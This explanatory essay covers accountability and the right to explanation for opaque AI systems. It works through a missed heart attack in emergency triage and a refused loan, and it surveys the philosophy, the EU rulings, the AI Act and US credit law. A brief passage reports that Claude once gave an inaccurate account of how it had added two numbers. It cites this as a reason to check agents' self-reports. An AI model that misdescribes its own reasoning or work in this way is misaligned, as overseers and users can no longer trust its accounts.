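A company that stores explosives may have to pay for the damage from an explosion, even if it was careful and nobody can work out the cause. Lawyers call this strict liability. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) mentions it as a case of accountability without moral responsibility. Product liability law already works partly this way, so the vendor might owe the woman compensation even if its argument from inability is sound.

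She would still have to connect her injury with the product, but she wouldn't need an explanation of the 2% to do that. A cardiologist can estimate how much heart muscle she lost during the three hours, and the hospital's records can show that she was sent to the waiting room because of the score.

Compensation matters a great deal to someone who can no longer work. Having to pay it also gives the vendor a reason to prevent injuries, even ones it doesn't understand. But suppose ten patients a year are injured this way and the vendor pays each of them €200,000, while retraining and retesting the network would cost €3 million a year. The vendor saves €1 million a year by paying the patients, and it never has to answer questions about their injuries.

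Novelli and colleagues write that accountability is, at its core, an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and justify it. It requires that each side recognise the other's authority, that the person answering be open to questioning, and that the questioning limit that person's power. On this account, a vendor that pays compensation but refuses to answer questions would meet its liability without being fully accountable.

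### The responsibility gap

The engineers' argument resembles an earlier one by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines which learn and act on their own create a "responsibility gap". People traditionally hold someone responsible for an action only if that person had enough control over it and knew what they were doing. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what a machine does after it has learned, neither meets these conditions. Blaming the machine makes little sense, so there is nobody to hold responsible.

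The triage case seems to fit. The engineers did not know that the network would give this patient 2%, the hospital's managers had never heard of her, and the doctor did not know that the score was wrong. Coeckelbergh points out that Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using. A doctor who acts on an opaque score is ignorant in this way.

The problem is worse when many people are involved. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, those who might be blamed included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person using the car, the pedestrian and the state. This "problem of many hands" arises with ordinary software too. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites Helen Nissenbaum, who had described it two decades earlier, along with the habits of treating bugs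 as inevitable and blaming the computer. She also complained that software developers flatly refused to answer for their products.

The gap looks smaller because people can be at fault without knowing exactly what harm they will cause. A man who fires a rifle into a wood where people are walking doesn't know whom he will hit, but he knows enough to be at fault. The vendor knew that its network would give some very sick patients low scores that the vendor would be unable to explain. It may not have foreseen that most of these patients would be women. If nobody could have foreseen that, there may be nobody to blame for the difference between men and women, but whoever decided to sell the network can still explain that decision.

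### To whom the designer answers

Discussions of responsibility usually focus on the person who acts, but Coeckelbergh gives equal attention to the person affected, whom philosophers call the "moral patient". He argues that explanations matter because those who act need to know what they are doing, and because those they affect may rightly demand reasons from them. The second reason, answerability, makes an explanation something one person owes another. A program that can produce explanations is useful only because it helps people give their own.

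This changes what the woman is asking for. Perhaps no one can answer "Why did the network produce 2%?", but the doctor can answer "Why did you leave me in the waiting room because of that number?" He might say that the program had been right every other time that month, or that he had eleven other patients. She can then judge whether those are good reasons. Coeckelbergh adds that people who explain themselves never list every cause, but choose what the other person wants and needs to know. That choice is easier if someone has asked the woman.

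His account also gives some reason to doubt "ought implies can". A bankrupt who cannot pay still owes the money. If explanations are like debts, the woman is still owed one even if the engineers cannot give it. This helps explain why an honest "we don't know" can sound more like an admission than an excuse. She still has no explanation, though, and where automated decisions are so fast that it is always too late to ask "why?", Coeckelbergh suggests that society should consider whether to allow them.

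A claim also needs someone to enforce it. Williams, Cloete and colleagues argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that transparency and explainability remain aspirations unless people can hold someone accountable for failing to provide them. The vendor may have promised transparency on its website, but that does little for the woman if she has nobody to complain to when the vendor refuses to answer.

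### From blame to reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the responsibility gap to argue for a particular kind of explanation. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, is to blame if he rejects April, a Black applicant, because of her race and sex. If a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reason, nobody seems to have excluded her.

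Baum and colleagues want someone to be responsible in such cases, partly for April's sake and partly because people who expect blame take more care. But the developer may not be blameworthy if nobody could have foreseen the discrimination, and if only the developer can be blamed, the companies that use the system have little reason to be careful with it. So a human should often make the final decision. Herbert, however, is responsible for a decision only if he knows what he is doing, which requires an explanation of the system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues think the best explanation for this purpose gives reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against the recommendation.

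Their argument is most persuasive when the person and the system have different information. Suppose the woman told the doctor that her mother had died of a heart attack at 60, which was not in her file. The file showed that she had stopped collecting her blood pressure tablets in the spring, which the doctor didn't know. Neither fact alone alarmed anyone, but the doctor could have put the two together if the program had displayed the facts it used.

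They also observe that people are responsible for what they do under a particular description. Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her. Similarly, the doctor may have to answer for leaving a patient with jaw pain in the waiting room, but not for treating women worse than men, a pattern he could not see from one patient.

The argument depends on the explanation being faithful and on the doctor having the time and authority to disagree. If the program displays "no chest pain, normal pulse" when the network was reacting to something else, the doctor has a false reason. He thinks he knows what he is doing but doesn't, and much of the blame shifts back to whoever designed the display. If he lacks the time or authority to disagree, the hospital has kept a human in the process mainly to have someone to blame.

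### The vendor, the hospital and the doctor

Cheon divides the duty by role. It falls first on developers, because only they can directly make an algorithm explicable. Organisations that adopt a system ("managing-users", in his terms) must get developers to do this, and regulators must make sure that it happens.

This tells everyone to help make the network explicable, but not what each of them owes the woman if it stays opaque. That can be worked out from what each could know and choose:

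| | What they chose | What they should be able to explain to her |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | the label for "urgent", the training records, the kind of model, the tests | why it used the ten-minute label, which patients the network fails most often, and what it told the hospital |
| Hospital | the product, the 5% limit, the staffing, the training | why it bought this program, why the limit is 5%, and whether it tested the program on its own patients |
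| Doctor | whether to follow the score | what he asked and saw, and why he agreed |

The shares also depend on who had which information. Suppose the vendor's brochure says that the network misses fewer than 5% of heart attacks. In its tests, 70% of the heart attacks were in men, and the network missed 3% of those and 9% of the ones in women:

0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 9% = 4.8%

The brochure is accurate. If the vendor had separate figures for men and women but published only the average, it must answer for most of what went wrong. If the vendor gave the hospital those figures and the hospital didn't pass them on, the hospital has more to explain. And if the doctor had them on a card in his pocket, he has to explain why he didn't think of them when a woman came in with an aching jaw. A vendor that never compared men with women cannot use ignorance as an excuse, because the comparison would have taken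 an afternoon.

Developers disagree about how much responsibility they bear for their systems. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One said that whether a system works in ten years is "not under our control" and that "we shouldn't really care about it". Another thought that the creators of a technology are as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. A third had found that users can ignore the cautions that come with a model, and that developers can do very little about it. The interviewees were all researchers at one public agency in early 2021, and developers at companies that sell AI might answer differently.

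The disclaimers are partly right. The vendor can't stop the hospital from raising its limit to 10% to shorten the queue, and the hospital alone would have to answer for that. But the ten-year example is a poor one because, as another interviewee explained, a model built on ten-year-old data no longer reflects current disease risks. A developer who knows this can put an expiry date on the model, as drug companies do on medicines.

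Explanations can also change who gets the blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a system that gives reasons looks like an agent that acts on them, so people may blame the system and forget its designers. They also worry that an explanation can make the recipients of decisions seem to have control that they lack, which a designer could exploit. If the program's printout listed "no chest pain reported", the vendor could suggest that the woman should have described her symptoms better.

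They say less about users such as the doctor, but note that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are closest to the harmful decision. A screen full of reasons would make the doctor's position worse, because he would appear to have everything he needed. Wiliński and Ranisch, in *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, likewise see the growing autonomy of medical AI as a challenge to how doctors answer to their patients.

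The evidence for this shift is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for harm about as much as they blamed humans, but the experiments did not test whether an explanation increased the blame. Their remedies make sense even if explanations don't have this effect. They prefer interpretable models to explanations made afterwards, and want a record of human decisions that begins when an organisation commissions a system. With such a record, the hospital could first find out who approved the ten-minute label, before anyone discussed how the patient had described her jaw.

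### A stricter standard for machines

Before the hospital bought the program, an experienced nurse did the triage. She too sent some people with heart attacks to the waiting room. If anyone asked why, she said the patients hadn't looked ill, and nobody demanded an account of what had happened in her brain.

John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2018 that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too. We explain one another's decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, and they thought explanations of algorithms should be of roughly the same kind. Babic and colleagues also compare the human mind to a black box, and note that a judge may not know the real causes of her own ruling. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead defend a double standard. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent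 than people, and apply their argument to automated transport.

There are good reasons to treat the nurse and the network differently. Her colleagues can question her, and because they have similar minds and training, they have a fair idea of the mistakes she is likely to make. A network might make one that no nurse would, such as scoring patients lower because the ambulance crew used a different form. Its mistakes can also affect more patients. A nurse might see 40 patients in a day, whereas a network used in 200 hospitals with 150 patients each per day would score 30,000.

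Developers can also test a network in ways that nobody can test a nurse. They can run it on 10,000 old cases overnight, changing one fact in each to see whether the output changes. Since engineers defend themselves by citing what they cannot do, it is fair to ask more of them where they can do more. A hospital should therefore test the network much more thoroughly than it tested the nurse, and keep better records of what the network does.

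The case for a stricter standard is weaker for explaining a single decision. Coeckelbergh thinks people should probably not ask more of those who build and use AI than of anyone else. If the nurse missed 8% of heart attacks and the network misses 4.8%, a hospital that refused to use the network because nobody can fully explain its scores would expose its patients to a greater risk of a missed heart attack. The hospital should still check whether the nurse was better than the network at detecting heart attacks in women.

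### Software that answers for itself

Hospitals may soon have several AI agents that pass work to one another. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what it would take for software to account for its conduct and demand the same of other software. In the three-phase model of accountability they adopt, one party reports what it did, the other questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction or require a change.

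In the emergency department, an agent that assigns beds might notice that a patient with a heart attack had waited three hours and ask the triage agent why. The triage agent would report the score, the limit and the facts it had used. The bed agent might then ask it to recheck anyone who had waited more than an hour. For this to work, the triage agent would have to decide in advance which information to keep in case somebody asked. Cranefield and Oren present this kind of system as a research agenda, so there is no trial yet to show whether such exchanges would catch mistakes.

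The triage agent's account could also be wrong. When Claude explained how it had added two numbers, it described a method it had not used. Another agent might accept a plausible account as readily as a person would. Someone would have to check the accounts against records and repeated runs.

Some of the consequences cannot fall on software. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, penalising those responsible, paying compensation, and preventing a repeat of the failure. An agent could help with the first and last by calling the patient back sooner and changing its own procedure. It has no money to compensate her, and although its designers can program it to avoid penalties, a penalty would not make it suffer. If the hospital forwarded her the agent's report and considered the matter closed, she would know more about her three-hour wait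 but would still have to find out who had put the agent in charge of the queue.

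## What the law makes developers and deployers explain

The EU had a law on automated decisions before it had ethics guidelines on AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights against a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data. For the woman who applied for a €20,000 loan, the controller is the bank. The company that built the bank's model usually isn't one, because it sold the bank software and never handled her application.

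### A disputed right

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The organisation must supply this around the time it obtains the data (Articles 13 and 14) and whenever the person asks (Article 15).

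No article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 does, in a list of safeguards, but recitals aren't binding.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR did not give people a right to have individual decisions explained. They read Articles 13 to 15 as requiring only a general description of the system, which a bank could write before anyone had applied for a loan. The European Parliament had wanted to put explanation in the binding text, but it ended up in a non-binding recital, and Wachter and her colleagues thought this was deliberate.

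Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is meaningful only if people can do something with it, and that a general description is of little use to someone who wants to contest a refusal. They also doubted that explaining a system differs much from explaining a decision, since a model normally gives the same output for the same input, and anyone who fully understands it can work out what it did with a particular file. This is true of a model with a dozen weights but helps less with a neural network, which nobody fully understands, so their argument about what "meaningful" means was stronger.

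### Who made the decision

The first important ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied scores, and that its customers made the decisions.

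If the courts had accepted this, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Expert Group's guidelines had left the same gap. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed the gap in the law in December 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency that calculated the score is then responsible for it.

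A lot therefore depends on how the lender uses the score. A bank that refuses every applicant whose score is above a fixed limit clearly draws strongly on it. If officers treat the score as one fact among many and often depart from it, the bank probably doesn't, and the applicant may lose her right to an explanation under Article 15. This gives banks a reason to claim that their officers exercise judgement. A regulator could test that claim by counting how often officers overrule the model. If they agreed with 998 of the last 1,000 scores, the bank would struggle to show that the scores were only advisory.

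### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of the dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court rejected that argument in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had told CK nothing new.

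CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert concluded that it had to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The agency also had to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had already received showed that her credit standing was very good, whereas the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

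In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and in a form they can understand. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it.

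The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. The Court added that the judges in Vienna could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, had proposed explanations of this kind in 2017.

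The words "actually applied" mean that a bank with an opaque model can't just list plausible factors that the model didn't use. If the bank sends an applicant weights from LIME, they may be wrong in her case, whereas it gets a counterfactual by running the real model. The Court also held that the complexity of the processing doesn't relieve the controller of its duty. The engineers' defence in the triage case therefore fails, and an organisation that can provide a counterfactual has little need for that defence.

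This makes the right workable but perhaps rather weak, because a counterfactual wouldn't tell the applicant why missed payments count for so much. The Court said only that a national court could find such an explanation sufficient, so another court might require more.

The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. Loi had criticised the Expert Group's draft for lacking a procedure to settle such conflicts, and the ruling provides one. The procedure also allows someone with access to the model to check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not have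 done from a letter. Her dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the ruling came more than five years after she won her first judgment.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The new wording would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to automate lending, but applicants would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Another proposed change could matter more for explanations, because it would let organisations refuse requests under Article 15 from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might try to use this against an applicant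 who is collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA replaced its score in March 2026. The old score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, and BIIA reports that the "basic score" SCHUFA gave consumers differed from the figure it showed businesses. The new score uses twelve criteria, each worth a set number of points, and anyone can add up the points to get a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA says that consumers and companies now see the same figure. It attributes the change to new consumer habits and a demand for transparency. It doesn't mention the court rulings, but they probably played a part.

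A score like this is close to the simple credit model with a dozen weights, and it shows that a large credit agency can use a model that simple. It also improves some of the rules; for example, PwC Legal notes that enquiries within 28 days now count as one, so people lose less by comparing offers from several lenders.

But many lenders don't use the new score yet. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and the agency expects about half of its customers to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval, so SCHUFA has allowed until the end of 2028 for the change. Until then, someone whose bank turns them down may look up a clear score that the bank never used.

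The new score has also drawn complaints, which vzbv collected from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers picked out striking cases, so these can't show how common the problems are. A man with more than €300,000 in accessible funds and no debts received 695 points. Another person lost points for switching to cheaper providers. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated normal features of being young as risks, and someone else asked what their flat had to do with their finances.

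These people could see how many points they had lost on each criterion, but they wanted to know why the criterion was used at all. Selbst and Barocas drew the same distinction between a model that people can follow and one that makes sense to them. Others complained that it was hard to get answers from SCHUFA. Some received only general remarks, and one man received no reply. Another wanted to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA offered to do so only if he paid for an official certificate.

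### A right that starts with the loan

Lenders also have duties under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Germany's implementing law also added a provision on scoring to the Federal Data Protection Act. The consumer federation vzbv describes this provision as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring.

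The directive applies whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, so an applicant no longer has to show that the decision was solely automated or that the lender drew strongly on a score. She can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her that it used automated processing and that she has a right to a human assessment.

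The duties to explain fall on the lender, so a bank can't send a loan applicant to the software company for an answer. Courts will have to decide how much detail a comprehensible explanation needs, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the obvious case to start with.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate lifts or medical devices, placing duties on both the company that supplies the product and the one that uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act* cites credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Annex III, the Act's list of such uses, also includes emergency patient triage.

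The provider, usually the developer, has most of the duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy among them. The provider must also identify and reduce risks for as long as the system is in use. The system must log events automatically.

For a bank, the most useful document is the instructions for use, in which the provider must state how accurate the system is, when it might cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The vendor of the triage network would probably have to give hospitals its separate figures for men and women as well as the 4.8% average. Developers would therefore owe their customers information that the Expert Group never said they owed. The instructions must also cover any features that help explain the output, but only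 "where applicable", so the provider of an opaque model might state that the model has no such features.

The applicant receives none of this information. She deals with the deployer, which must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, and must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Under Article 86, it must also explain individual decisions.

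The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision. It seems to cover both the bank's 6% limit and its model's 9%, since both are main elements of the refusal.

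The weakness is that a bank might comply by writing that the model estimated a 9% risk, that the limit is 6%, and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception. The woman would know what role the system played but not why it produced that estimate. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says deployers should also disclose the data they used and how it led to the outcome, in enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to the authorities. BEUC argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense here as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. That reading is reasonable, but the "main elements" of a decision are still less than the procedure and principles behind it.

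Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In lending, the GDPR and the credit directive usually provide it. Article 86 should matter more in hiring. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing a model's ranking, the recruiter's involvement may take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and hiring has no equivalent of the credit directive.

### Whether Article 86 has moved

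Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Legislators cited the lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026.

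The 2026 regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 didn't change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. Read alone, Article 86 has applied since that date. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which classifies them as high-risk, was postponed. On this reading, the right is in force but covers no systems until December 2027.

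Another amended provision, Article 111(2), could leave an applicant without a right to an explanation, even if Annex III already lists the systems and a bank doesn't need technical standards to explain a refusal. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Chapter III rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that bought its neural network last year could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without ever having to explain a decision to anyone under Article 86.

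The exemption also covers further copies. According to the recitals to the amending regulation, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. So a software company could sell an opaque credit model to one bank in November 2027 and the same model to ten more banks a year later. The exemption is indefinite except for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

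### What developers of general-purpose models must report

Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. FPF notes that developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from both duties.

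Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, generally the most capable models, must do more. They have to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Signatories to the Commission's code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a report on each of these models, justifying their conclusion that its risks are acceptable. According to the European Parliament note, the code doesn't give companies the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and the Commission had not asked for standards on these models by October 2026.

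In these reports, developers explain what they have done about danger, and the authority that receives them has powers that METR lacks. The 2026 amendments strengthened the AI Office's powers over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The AI Office can order a company to give it access to such a system and explain how the system works. Inspectors can question staff, and the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that the company fails to give correct or complete answers. These powers don't cover systems that banks provide, which are the responsibility of financial supervisors. No developer has to explain why its model gave a particular answer to a particular user.

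### When nobody can prove the defect

Credit rules don't help the 58-year-old woman whose heart attack the triage network missed. To get compensation from the vendor under product liability law, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The defect and the causal link are hard to prove when nobody can say why the network gave her 2%.

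A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes the woman's claim easier to prove. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

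Even after seeing the evidence, she may find her case excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity. She then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court must presume whichever she has shown to be likely, and the vendor has to rebut the presumption. According to the recitals, people making claims about AI don't have to explain the system's characteristics or how these make their case harder to prove.

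The vendor's test results could be enough. Its network missed 3% of heart attacks in men and 9% in women. If the court regards the extra misses among women as the defect, the share of missed women who were harmed by it is roughly:

(9 − 3) ÷ 9 ≈ 67%

About two out of three women whose heart attacks the network missed would have scored high enough if it had worked as well for women as for men. A court could reasonably find that this patient was probably one of them, even though nobody has explained her 2% score. The vendor would then need evidence that something else was responsible, and its engineers' inability to explain the score would count against it.

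The new rules cover only products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so a network the hospital already uses would normally fall under the 1985 directive. The vendor may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though that would be hard to argue if a comparison that takes an afternoon could have revealed it.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the cost of a refused loan or discrimination as such. The Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove claims that someone was at fault for harm involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

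### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for turning down applications since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant of the decision. In this "adverse action notice", the lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just write that the applicant's score was too low, so the 9% would not be a sufficient reason.

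Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to credit. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there for too short a time.

The commentary also describes two ways to choose the main reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose higher points are better:

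| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Payment record | 10 | 18 | 26 |

She is 10 points short on debt and 8 on her payment record compared with people who barely passed, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 12 points short on debt and 16 on her payment record, so her payment record becomes the main reason. The commentary allows either comparison, so the main reason depends on the choice of comparison group, as it does with Shapley values.

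In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance applying these rules to complex algorithms. The bureau concluded that lenders must still give specific reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It can withdraw the guidance without a vote in Congress, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it is in the Act itself.

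The American duty applies however the lender reached its decision, which fits Robbins's view that the need for reasons should depend on the decision rather than the machine. Applicants can also ask for an explanation without knowing that a model was involved. But the Act gives them no right to a human review, and the notice may tell them much less than a good European explanation would.

### The refused applicant

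Suppose the woman applied for her €20,000 loan at the end of November 2026. Her bank runs the neural network itself and turns down everyone above 6%.

| Who | What they owe her now |
|---|---|
| The bank | notice of the refusal and of the automated processing; on request, her data, an explanation of the assessment, and a human review |
| The software company | normally nothing, because it neither lent money nor handled her data |
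| A credit agency, if the bank drew strongly on its score | her data and an explanation of how it calculated that score |

If the software company calculated scores itself and sold them to banks, as SCHUFA does, it might also owe her an explanation. She can't safely rely on Article 86 of the AI Act yet, and she may never be able to if the bank never changes the network significantly.

The GDPR requires the bank to answer her even if nobody knows why the estimate was 9%. If it doesn't, she can go to court or complain to the data protection authority, which can order the bank to answer and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Either the court or the authority can make the bank run her application again with different facts and tell her what changes, which its engineers can do without understanding the network.

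Suppose the bank does this and reports that her estimate would have been 5% if she had no missed payments. If her data show that the missed payments were on the phone contract somebody else took out in her name, she can have the record corrected and ask for a review.

If the payments were hers, she may want to know why the limit is 6% rather than 8%. Neither the ruling in CK's case nor the credit directive clearly obliges the bank to give its reasons for the limit, even though the limit is the easiest part of the decision to explain.

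The hardest case would be an applicant whose data are correct and for whom no small change in the data consistently changes the result, so the bank has nothing intelligible to report. The bank could tell an officer to decide without the network and give his own reasons. But if the bank still used the network to assess her, the credit directive would entitle her to an explanation of that assessment. To comply, the bank would have to assess her again without the network or replace the network with a model it can explain.
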